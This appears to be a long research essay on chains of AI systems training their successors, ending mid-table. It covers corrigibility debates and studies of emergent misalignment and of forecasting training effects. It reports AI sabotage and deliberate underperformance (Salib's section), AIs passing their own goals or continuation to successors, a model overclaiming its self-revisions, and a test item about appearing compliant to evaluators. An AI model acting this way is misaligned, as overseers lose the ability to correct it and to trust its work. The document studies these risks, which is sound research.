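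Byrnes rejected the analogy, but he said he had no idea which route would make safe AGI easier, and he expected hard inner alignment problems on both. In an online discussion, he explained his worry with a story that replaces blind evolution with a demigod called Ev. She lives on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants to design humans with high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and chooses its rewards carefully, so that injury causes pain and sweet food brings pleasure that depends on hunger. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the settings, and then lets them run for 100,000 years without stepping in again.

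Modern life would still surprise Ev. Some people care about the position of Jupiter or refuse to walk under ladders. Others dislike the hunger she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it, or take Adderall to change how they pay attention. People also invent ice cream and soft drinks, and satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. In Byrnes's comparison, Ev stands for AGI programmers, and adult humans stand for AGIs that act on their own and invent new technology.

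A designer with better foresight would have avoided some of these surprises. If she understood her learners, she would know that they seek whatever triggers the sweetness detector, not the nutrition it is supposed to indicate, and she could have tied the reward more closely to the body's later condition. She could also have foreseen that sex might become separate from having children, and strengthened the reward for raising them. She could have predicted that creatures who learn from coincidence and copy one another would develop superstitions, though probably not which ones, because their content depends on accidents and on what other people already believe. She may not need to predict the content if every version is harmless.

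Other surprises arise because humans change the world in which Ev's rewards operate. Suppose a food's value for health equals its sweetness up to 10 units, then falls by one for each further unit. Nothing on the savannah is sweeter than 10, so a reward for sweetness matches health perfectly there, and no test on local food would reveal a flaw. Once people can make food with a sweetness of 30, the most rewarding food has a health value of −10. People use their new abilities to produce more of what they already like, so they change their environment towards conditions where the reward and Ev's purpose disagree, rather than at random.

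Ev could have caught this error by offering her test subjects something much sweeter than fruit, but she would have had to imagine situations that did not exist yet and that her humans might create. She could not list them all, because the learning algorithm is useful for its ability to find things she did not think of. Drugs that alter hunger and attention add another difficulty, because they let people change the reward system itself to serve goals they learned under it. Ev could reduce the conflict between those goals and people's drives by planning ahead, but she would have to predict which drives people would come to reject.

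### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett described a designer with the same problem in an essay that circulated in 1986. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs protection and energy for about four hundred years, and you cannot count on your descendants to provide them. You could build a fixed installation in a well-chosen place, but it could not move if someone decided to run a freeway through it. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger.

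You will be unconscious throughout, so the robot has to make its own plans. It may meet other robots guarding other sleepers and competing for the same resources, and it needs to judge when to cooperate with them. It will derive further goals of its own, including projects that last a century, from its overall goal of preserving you. Some of these goals may be unwise despite your best efforts. Another robot might persuade it to put a different mission ahead of yours.

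Dennett asked whether a machine's states can have meaning of their own or only borrow it from the machine's makers. He used the robot to argue that humans are in the same position, since we are machines that selection built to preserve our genes, and our interests can differ from theirs. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being surprised that philosophers dismissed this idea as too radical, although it rested on uncontroversial biology.

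The story also shows a limit of planning ahead. If you could foresee every danger until 2401, you could write down the right response to each one and would not need a robot that plans. You build one because you cannot foresee them all, and its ability to plan gives it room to form goals you did not choose. A simpler machine would have less room to do this, but it might not survive the freeway. More foresight can improve the robot's judgement and its initial goal without making its later goals fully predictable.

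Ev's rewards were imperfect substitutes for what she wanted, whereas Dennett gives the robot the right ultimate goal but lets it go wrong through poor plans or outside influence. Both problems can occur in a chain of AI systems that train their successors. If the robot wore out after a century and had to build and train its own replacement, the sleeper would also depend on its judgement about training, and could not supply an anchor before 2401.

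### The components of foresight

Foresight in these examples has three main components: a model of the learner, tests before release, and the chance to retry. The designer uses the model to predict which goals a given method will produce. Tests expose errors while the designer can still act on them. Retrying lets the designer use what was learned from the tests or from later failures, which makes up for weak prediction but doesn't directly improve it.

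| Designer | Model of the learner | Tests before release | Chance to retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | None | None: animals live or die in the real world | In every generation, while the population survives |
| Dog breeder | Rough knowledge of inherited traits | Watches animals before breeding from them | In every generation |
| Ev | Detailed | On the savannah only | Until she lets humans run |
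| Dennett's sleeper | Detailed | Possible, but not for four centuries | Until falling asleep |

Evolution had no model of the learner and no tests, but it could lose countless animals, and many species, without the whole process ending. An AI developer may be in the opposite position, with a fair model of the learner and extensive tests, but no second chance if a very capable system escapes control. The analogy can therefore mislead in both directions. A modest amount of planning would have prevented many of evolution's errors, but its recovery from errors relied on a tolerance for failure that people may not have.

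To retry, a developer must also notice the fault and still be able to replace the system. Retrying takes more work with each further layer of models. If people discover a flaw in Model A only after it has trained Model B and Model B has trained Model C, correcting A does not change B or C. The developers would have to check or retrain both, and check any data, graders and tests those models had produced.

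## Whether a nearly aligned designer would remove the remaining error

Developers would have much less to repair along a chain if a flawed Model A suspected that its goals were wrong and tried to give Model B better ones. Paul Christiano has argued that some imperfect AI systems would do this. If he is right, the carryover factor in a chain of such systems is below 1, so inherited errors shrink from layer to layer.

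### Christiano's argument

Christiano made his case in the essay *Corrigibility*. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it and helps them correct it. He calls the person in charge the overseer.

An ordinary agent prefers to build agents that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of the overseer's preferences, its successors will probably inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even where these differ from its own. It may know the overseer's preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would rather have a successor that gets them right. It therefore tries to give its successor a more accurate version than its own, and the successor, which starts closer to the overseer's preferences, does the same when it builds the next agent.

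Christiano describes a basin of attraction, in which any system that starts close enough to a certain end point would move towards it. Developers would only have to build a system that starts somewhere in the basin. He compares a chain of such systems to a walk along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

Suppose Model A in the hospital example assigns a 70% probability to the hospital wanting firm summaries and 30% to it wanting hedged ones. Giving Model B the right goal is worth 10 points to Model A, and asking the radiologists subtracts 1 point. Training Model B on its best guess is worth 7 points on average, and asking first is worth 9, so Model A asks. If Model A instead has the goal of producing firm summaries for their own sake, training Model B to write them is worth 10 points, and asking would only subtract 1. Both versions of Model A may write identical summaries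 today.

Model A consults the radiologists because it is corrigible, but the correction comes from their answer. A chain of corrigible designers therefore still needs an anchor, such as the radiologists' answers. A corrigible designer looks for that anchor, while a designer attached to its own goals may ignore it or filter it out.

Researchers use the word "corrigible" in several ways, and not all of them give a basin. Jeremy Gillen compares three in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025):

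- In Yudkowsky's original version, the system understands that it may be flawed, so it allows repairs and avoids drastic actions. Its designers have to get this one property right at the start and can then improve everything else. There is no basin around corrigibility itself.
- In Christiano's version, the system acts to get the overseer's approval for what it does at each point.
- In Max Harms's version, the system's ultimate goal is to empower the people it serves without manipulating them. Harms expects a nearly corrigible system to help people make it fully corrigible, because it does not protect itself from change.

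### The overseer's preferences and human values

Christiano's basin leads to what the overseer prefers, which may be wrong, as Wei Dai argues in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. An overseer may give too much weight to the ideology of the day, avoid arguments against their own moral beliefs, or misjudge which new experiences are safe. Dai treats the overseer and the corrigible AI together as one agent with a distorted version of the overseer's true values. For that agent to converge on the true values, there would have to be a basin around human values too. But developers could then also rely on that basin when building systems that try to learn human values directly, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage over that approach.

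One commenter guessed that a basin around human values exists for people who are careful enough. Good principles for finding mistakes are easier to get right than answers to particular moral questions, and someone with good principles may remove errors faster than they add them. Dai doubted that people would be this careful, because he counted at most three people working full time on the relevant questions. Another commenter argued that a corrigible system at least avoids making a wrong guess permanent. Dai answered that an overseer who dislikes criticism could still make errors permanent through such a system.

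In a chain of AI designers, any mistake in the original intent remains even if each designer brings the next system closer to that intent.

Roger Dearnaley is more hopeful about human values. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, he argues that a sufficiently capable system with nearly right goals would work out that it should learn what people value, even if nobody had built it to do so. He sets three conditions:

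- The system must be willing to change its goals. It can't use its present goals to judge the change, because by that standard any change looks like a loss.
- It must care about what people want. Understanding what they want is not enough, so the system has to be roughly aligned already.
- Its revisions must bring it closer on balance without taking it out of the basin along the way. Dearnaley considers this a large research project, which only a capable system could help with.

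Dearnaley also suggests an argument that might persuade such a system. A constructed object has the purpose its maker gave it, so an AI system's purpose is what its makers intended. If another AI system built it, that purpose traces back through each designer to the people who built the first one. A designer that accepted this would measure itself against those people's intent rather than its immediate designer's goals. However, the argument moves only a system that already cares about its makers' purpose. Similarly, learning about natural selection does not make people pursue genetic fitness. Dearnaley thinks that self-interest suits evolved beings but not constructed ones, though a system could understand this distinction and still keep its goals.

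Two designers equally far from the original intent can therefore have opposite effects on a chain. A designer that treats the difference as a mistake will try to remove it from its successor, while one whose goals include the difference will try to preserve it.

### Gradual drift out of the basin

A designer that starts out corrigible may not stay that way. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes imagined an AI system that tries to do whatever its supervisor wants. As it learns how much she cares about her best friend, it comes to care about the friend too. It then considers what it would do if the supervisor ever tried to hurt the friend, and decides to keep helping her with everything except that. The exception will probably never matter, but the system is no longer corrigible. Byrnes admitted that the story is made up and treats the system like a person, but he thought the same was true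 of the case for the basin.

Another participant replied that any goal can drift in this way, including the goal of making money, and that agents get better at keeping their goals stable as they become more intelligent. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain will soon press one, but an adult who knows what the buttons do can avoid them. On this view, the basin argument applies only to agents that already know how to keep their goals stable.

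Byrnes agreed that the problem was general, but said that people used the basin argument as if it solved the problem. An agent cannot fully plan against drift, because it doesn't know in advance what it will learn or think, and afterward it may not want its old goals back. He also asked whether an agent would be able to keep its goals stable before it was capable enough to be dangerous if they drifted. If it becomes dangerous first, the participant's reply does not help.

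His other example concerns what "nearly corrigible" means. Suppose a system does whatever its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. If one request in a million involves the frogs, the system behaves correctly 99.9999% of the time. But it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, and as a designer it would try to pass the exception on to the systems it trains, so carryover for this error is 1. A system can therefore behave almost exactly like a corrigible one and still be outside the basin.

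One possible safeguard Byrnes mentioned is to keep an unchanged copy of an earlier version of the system, run it from time to time, and let it undo changes it considers harmful. In a chain of designers, a copy of an early designer could do this, as long as it understood what the later ones were doing.

### Faults that appear only after testing

Gillen accepts that a corrigible system would let people keep repairing it, but he expects the repairs to stop helping too early. He compares AI developers to people building a new kind of cargo ship who can test it only on a lake. Leaks and drag show up quickly, and the builders fix them. But a storm at sea, after ten years of wear, strains the ship in ways that no lake test can reproduce. The builders have to estimate those strains and strengthen the parts in advance, because the ship may still sink if they fix only the problems they find on the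 lake.

An AI system's goals are severely tested once it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it acts as it does. The system may then discover a desire that it never considered while it had no means of acting on it. It may also examine a habit that had kept its behaviour acceptable, and drop it. Developers can do little more than guess how training affects behaviour in situations very different from those in training. Their easiest repair is to train against examples of the bad behaviour. This may remove the cause, or it may only teach the system to pass the test, in which case the developers have also lost their evidence of the problem.

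A corrigible system could warn its developers, but Gillen thinks it is mostly in the same position as they are, because it also has to guess what it will want after changes it has not yet gone through. A commenter suggested that the system might notice a problem as it arises and report it while it still wants to. Gillen agreed that this could happen, for example if a system that relies on an overseer's judgement gradually realizes that it knows more than the overseer. But he expects most such changes to be quick, because people who stop endorsing a habit usually do so as soon as they think about it. Other replies pointed out that people often take a long time to act differently afterwards, and that religious believers tend to lose their faith in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison with believers. The developers would be like a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early, which sometimes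 works.

The disagreement is therefore partly about speed, because only slow changes leave time for a warning. Gillen agrees that each repaired fault improves the odds, but he considers this path almost certain to fail. He estimates the risk by imagining flaws that would survive all the tests and judging how plausible each one is. He admits that this method may lead him to overestimate it.

Gillen describes one way the process could end well. The engineers or their AI agents might realize that they are not good enough at finding faults and call for a pause while researchers develop systems that people can understand. A corrigible designer could help by refusing to vouch for a successor whose goals it can't predict.

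### What the designer counts as a flaw

Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system better able to fix its flaws will still decide for itself what a flaw is. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another online supplement to their book, they point out that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined does not necessarily become kinder. Some people do become kinder when they reflect, but they use other human motives to settle the conflict between spite and harmony. An AI system's drives would be stranger, and it would settle conflicts between them using other drives of its own.

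Reflection could also undo partial success. If developers managed to give a system something like human curiosity, the system might reflect on that drive and replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention drug addiction, where one change to a person's mind leads to the next and the person may never want to reverse them.

Christiano's argument can answer much of this objection, because it doesn't depend on intelligence leading to kindness. It requires the designer to count any difference from what the overseer wants as a flaw. Such a designer would move in the right direction while following its own judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training will produce a system that already wants to have humane goals. They argue that a system without that wish may still change its goals, but is very unlikely to change them to humane ones.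 The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely training is to produce a designer inside the basin.

The designer would also have to keep the standard after reflecting on it. Gillen compares Yudkowsky's version of corrigibility to a person who follows fixed moral rules because they might misjudge the consequences of breaking them. If that person came to trust their judgement completely, they would have no reason to keep the rules. A corrigible designer would therefore have to stay unsure about parts of its reasoning while it became confident about many other things. Gillen thinks this is possible in principle but would be an impressive achievement.

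### Salib's reason not to build a successor

A designer that wants to keep its goals may prefer not to build a successor at all. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a more capable AI system threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons it threatens people.

Suppose a company has trained a system, AI1, to make paper clips, and AI1 considers training a more capable system, AI2. If AI1 copied its own reward, which counts only the clips that a system makes itself, AI2 would gain nothing from AI1's clips and would compete with it for metal. AI1 could avoid this by having both systems share a single reward, but it may not value what the reward measures. If it was bending wire whenever it earned reward, it may have come to value bending. AI2 might find that casting is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would then earn more reward, but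 for AI1 it would be a dangerous failure. AI1 could not simply copy its real goal into AI2 either, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that AI1 cannot interpret.

Salib argues that whether a system builds a successor depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to see the danger, improve AI, and align a successor. He expects them in that order because seeing the danger takes only part of the knowledge needed to improve AI, and there are many more ways to build a capable system than a capable and aligned one. A system would then see the danger before it could build a successor, and would wait until it could align one. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems get to decide. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* gives a shorter version of the argument and makes an exception for a misaligned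 system that can solve alignment itself.

That exception matters for a chain, because such a system would align its successors to its own goals. The delay would end, and the chain would pass on a wrong goal more accurately than before. Salib hopes people will use the delay to solve alignment first.

Several readers of Salib's shorter version replied that AI systems could improve themselves in small, safe steps. They could run on faster processors, add a search engine, train narrow helper models, or make copies that are deleted after each task. They could also keep backups. Salib agreed that some changes are safer, but he expects these to bring smaller gains. He also argued that a system whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it would not restore a backup. Byrnes's safeguard avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the earlier version.

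Small steps reduce the total error only under some conditions. Suppose a chain replaces ten layers that each add an error of 1 with a hundred layers that each add 0.1, and carryover is 1. If all the errors point the same way, the total is 10 in both cases. If their directions are random, the typical total falls from about 3.2 to 1.

People may also order an AI system to proceed. Salib concedes that developers could push capabilities further against the systems' wishes. The agents in the experiments described so far trained other models because researchers told them to. A designer that objected might still comply, and then its fear would not slow the chain. It might instead work badly on purpose. Salib suggests that AI systems could stop people from building more capable ones by corrupting data and adding bugs to code. If this happened during training, developers might see only a series of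 disappointing results.

Finally, an AI system may not care about keeping its goals. Salib's argument applies only to a designer that cares what happens after a successor takes over. If a model's only goal is to complete its current task, it has no such reason to hold back from building a successor. It also has no reason to correct an inherited error, so people would have to do all the checking.

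| What the designer wants for its successor | If it can't control what the successor learns | If it can |
|---|---|---|
| The original intent | Asks for help or delays | Error shrinks, provided it can find out what people want |
| Its own goals | Delays if it is free to, otherwise risks drift | Passes on a wrong goal faithfully |
| Nothing in particular | Unchecked drift | Follows its instructions, including any mistakes in them |

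### Early tests with language models

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, looked for early signs that a model might abandon its alignment when it reflects. They call a property reflectively stable if an AI system would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. They reason that long tasks require a system to step back from a failing plan and reconsider it, and that a system that does this very thoroughly may also reconsider the goals that keep it aligned. They therefore measured how well models step back and how they treat unstable preferences.

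To test whether models step back and reconsider their method, researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that factoring could not solve and told them to try factoring first. The researchers interrupted each written solution at intervals to ask whether the model should change its method. A model that steps back at the right time should start to answer yes shortly before it switches. GPT-4 showed this pattern, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. A further test, in which models chose repeatedly between three options with uncertain payoffs, showed no clear trend.

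Lucassen and colleagues measured models' preferences using the card game Dominion. For 50 random sets of six cards, each model chose between every pair. Some choices formed cycles, in which a model preferred card A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers asked whether to remove a cycle, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept its cycles.

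Lucassen and colleagues conclude that both risk factors may grow with capability, but they call the results very preliminary. They compared only two models on these measures, and the answers changed noticeably with the wording of the question about switching methods. Removing a cycle from preferences about cards is also very different from giving up a goal. Dearnaley's first condition for convergence is a willingness to revise one's preferences. GPT-4 was willing to revise some of its preferences, but the experiment doesn't show whether revision would bring a model closer to what people want.

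Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six newer and older models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted and tested new versions, and decided when to stop. In 54 runs, the prompts kept returning to values such as honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in a GPT-4o run that lasted 101 rounds. This is some evidence against rapid drift, but the study measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved. Each model's parameters also stayed the same, so one trained network wrote every version of its prompt, whereas the network would change at each step in a chain that trains new models.

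Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its own draft revisions and stopped within ten rounds in every run. GPT-4o rejected 3.6% and chose to stop in only one of its nine runs. In one round, it claimed a remarkable improvement after changing little more than adjectives and section labels. A designer that sincerely wants to remove its flaws could also mistake superficial changes for improvements.

Self-revision can also make different designers converge towards a middle point. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes coding agents that start with different values, such as openness or conservation. On one set of programming tasks, letting the agents revise their values in every round reduced the differences between their scores to about a third. Agents that started with openness did worse than they would have without revision, and agents that started with conservation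 did better. Such convergence helps a designer with poor values and harms one with good values, much as the shared prior does in a chain of Bayesian learners.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked models how they would set up a successor. They trained variants of each of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model means by "I". Depending on the variant, "I" meant the model's parameters, the running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions. In one scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor on an operator's instructions and will retire once the successor is in use. The model can train the successor to be a continuation of itself, to put the old model's instructions first, or to follow the operator.

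| What the model identifies with | Own continuation | Old model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Parameters | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The models without added training mostly chose to have a successor follow the operator, as Christiano's argument requires. But when another scenario left out that option and asked whether a successor should have the models' preferences or different ones, they chose their own about 98% of the time. Their deference may therefore depend on whether the question mentions someone to defer to.

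The variants that identified with their model family show that a model can accept correction without passing it on to its successor. They were 17 to 35 percentage points less likely than the original models to reject a change to their parameters, running process, goal or preferences, yet they made the successor their own continuation 48% of the time. Christiano's argument needs a designer that both accepts correction and builds the successor that the overseer wants.

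In all of these cases, the models chose between listed options in imagined situations, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. A model may also recognize which answer people expect. In one test question from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model chooses between aligning its successor with an official specification and aligning it with the model's own values while making it look compliant to evaluators. The wording makes the approved answer obvious, so a model that chooses it might still behave differently when it designs real training.

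## Experiments on how well the results of training can be predicted

Even a designer that wants its successor to have the right goals needs to know which training method will produce them. Researchers can test how well training results can be predicted by forecasting what a training run will do to a model and then doing the run. Several such runs have surprised the people who designed them. The best current forecasts beat chance, but they are not yet reliable enough for a designer to depend on them alone.

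### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published an experiment on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice, deceived users or praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment, and inoculation prompting is meant to prevent it.

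GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the questions the researchers featured, and 5.7% on a second set they had chosen in advance. One critic pointed out that a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests scored almost the same on the second set, at 5.2%. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* also argues that the usual scoring method overstates the effect, because it counts some kinds of answers that do not show misalignment spreading to new behaviour.

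Evans told 80,000 Hours that his team ran a small survey without revealing the result, and that the respondents did not expect it. He also knew of no theory that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, describes the respondents as experts and says their answers showed that the result was highly unexpected.

The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the flaws from the code, and mostly disappeared when the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The intentions that the examples imply the assistant has therefore seem to matter more than the code itself. Evans suggests that the model fits the examples by changing the assistant's personality. An assistant that is malicious in general may be easier to learn than one that is malicious only about Python code and kind about everything else, because the second kind rarely appears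 in the text that models learn from. This preference works like the prior in a chain of Bayesian learners, but Evans and his colleagues inferred it after seeing the result.

The researchers found another case by accident. After training on only nineteenth-century bird names, a model answered other questions as if it lived in that century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing the period's views about women. The same data have this effect on some models but not others, and they do not yet know why.

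### Training on answers that a model rejects

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, produced broad misalignment by training models on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They prompted Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to answer incorrectly and then to make each answer worse in three rounds of rewriting. Another model rated how wrong the answers were, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. In one set of examples, the mildest wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the worst has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

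They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each level and asked each copy about unrelated subjects. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on the mildest errors and over 60% after training on the worst. The model's general abilities changed little.

They attribute the misalignment to a conflict between what the model states and what it believes. They measure belief by the probability the model gives each option in a multiple-choice question, and by a probe, a simple classifier that reads from the network's internal state whether it represents a statement as true. After training, the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right ones. The more strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 in all four subjects on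 the questions from the insecure-code study.

A second experiment changed one fact at a time. For each of 12 recent events, the researchers had a model write two datasets that assert the same false outcome. They instructed the model to state the falsehood and never admit that it was false when writing the first dataset, and described a world in which the falsehood was true for the second. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only questions and answers. Models trained on the second dataset were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts and mostly came to believe the false outcome. Among models trained on the first, those that still believed more strongly in the true outcome tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

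This evidence fits the explanation but does not prove it. The two datasets also differ in wording, and when two models still believed the truth to the same degree, the one trained on the first version still tended to be more misaligned. The experiments covered only Qwen and Gemma models and one kind of fine-tuning. If the explanation is right, training on a true update could also cause misalignment when the update contradicts what a model learned earlier and the model doesn't accept it.

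A designer who screened these data for harmful content would have found almost nothing. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of the examples in datasets of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

### Good behaviour in the wrong context

Training can cause misalignment even when all the training data is appropriate for its setting. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) study behaviour that may suit one setting but not another. For example, a farmer can reasonably select animals by sex, but an employer should not select staff that way. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 appropriate answers from one setting and tested them on 1,000 similar questions from another. The ranges below cover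 the four models.

| Training data | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of users' data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Facts about risky acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

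On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, none of these models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time, so a general test would have missed the problem. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help. Adding 50 good examples about users' privacy returned privacy failures to their original level. However, a designer has to know which setting is at risk before writing such examples.

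Bakman and colleagues trace the failure to similar internal representations. Suppose one part of the network multiplies its input *h* by a table of parameters *W*. If training changes *W* by Δ*W*, the output changes by *h*Δ*W*, so the outputs for similar inputs change in similar ways. Before training, the models represented questions about research data and questions about users' data in much the same way, so a change that made the model recommend keeping research data also made it recommend keeping users' data.

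Two experiments tested this. The first measured how training had shifted the representations of the training questions, then added the same shift to an untrained model while it answered the test questions. This produced far more misaligned answers than a random shift. The second made the representations of the two kinds of question less similar during training, which reduced misalignment in most settings. However, the model also learned the training answers less well (its average loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, instead of to 0.94), so weaker learning may explain part of the improvement.

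The researchers had built the test questions to resemble the training questions, which probably enlarges the effect. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. The effect also appeared when they used existing data, 391 questions picked from the public training set Dolly. These questions ask a model to choose among options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on them led to more unfair choices between groups of people than training on 391 random Dolly questions. Bakman and colleagues conclude that inspecting training data is not enough to predict how aligned a model will be.

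### Forecasts from training data

Designers can also inspect a dataset by measuring a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits. To find the vector for dishonesty, for example, they subtract the average activations for honest responses from the average for dishonest ones. Before fine-tuning a model on a new dataset, a designer can run the data through the model and measure how far its activations point in that direction. Chen's team reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a vector and how much of the trait it shows afterwards.

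Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a case where this warning fails. The persona vector signals for dishonesty and overconfidence rose as the answers in their data became more wrong. But the signals were about equally strong for the two versions of each false fact, although one version misaligned the model more. The signals seem to have reflected that the data were false, but not how much harm the data would do. Persona vectors also cover only traits that someone has thought to look for.

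Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how well such methods predict side effects. They trained models on one value at a time, using 49 values drawn from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, and measured the change in 66. Suppose a model acts on a certain value in a fraction *a* of the test cases before training and *a*′ afterwards. The effect is

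$$G = \begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because it closes half of the remaining gap, and a fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5. The researchers checked whether values with similar representations inside the untrained model had larger effects on each other. The best methods, which use activations, reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. No similarity-based method could have scored above about 0.89, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, but their effects on each other can differ. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects, so most side effects would still be unexpected.

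Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the size of a change. They average a model's activations over the training examples and add this average *h* to the activations *a* of the untrained model while it answers test questions:

$$\tilde a = a + \alpha h.$$

The number α sets the strength. The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of training. The test data were built to make a model favour something they look unrelated to, such as pandas. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

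| Favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third gets the direction right but misses most of the change, and the fourth gets the direction wrong. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. A designer who had not yet trained the model would have to choose α without knowing which value worked.

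*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. Forecasters predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase a given failure, such as flattery or deception. The benchmark has more than 5,000 of these questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. The main score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

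| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Model forecasting its own training | 0.448 |
| Leading models, prompted with examples of the data | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Open model trained on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 |
| Simple formula combining the four signals | 0.801 |

The four signals are how often the failure increased in earlier training runs, how consistently the data push towards it, how broadly they push towards misbehaviour in general, and how often the model already misbehaves. A language model reads the data to estimate the second and third. The formula is a logistic regression fitted to earlier runs with other models and other data.

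The formula's probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average squared error of 0.134. Failures increased in about 22% of cases, so always forecasting 22% would have given an error of about 0.17. But the benchmark measures misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, each dataset has only about 1,000 examples, and the method covers only failures on its list. Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspect training examples. This reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice questions in most cases, but a test with longer conversations showed no clear benefit.

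### Forecasts of which method will work

Language models have done better than people at a related task, predicting which of two research ideas, such as two ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, will score higher on a set of tests. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared 25 human experts with a system that combined a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a program that retrieves relevant papers. On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and beat the experts by a large margin. On unpublished ideas, including some that an AI system had proposed, it was right 63.6% of the time.

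This skill could help an automated alignment researcher decide which experiments to run. But predicting which method will score higher is different from predicting what goals a model will learn. The higher-scoring method can still teach a model something its designer did not want, so a designer that improved only at this kind of forecast would build more capable successors without making them better aligned.

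### Documents chosen to shape a model

Designers can also try to steer a model's dispositions before fine-tuning. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Midtraining is a shorter stage that follows, often with better data. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether stories and articles about AI systems influence how a model behaves when acting as an AI assistant. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

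| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices on topics the added documents covered | Misaligned choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
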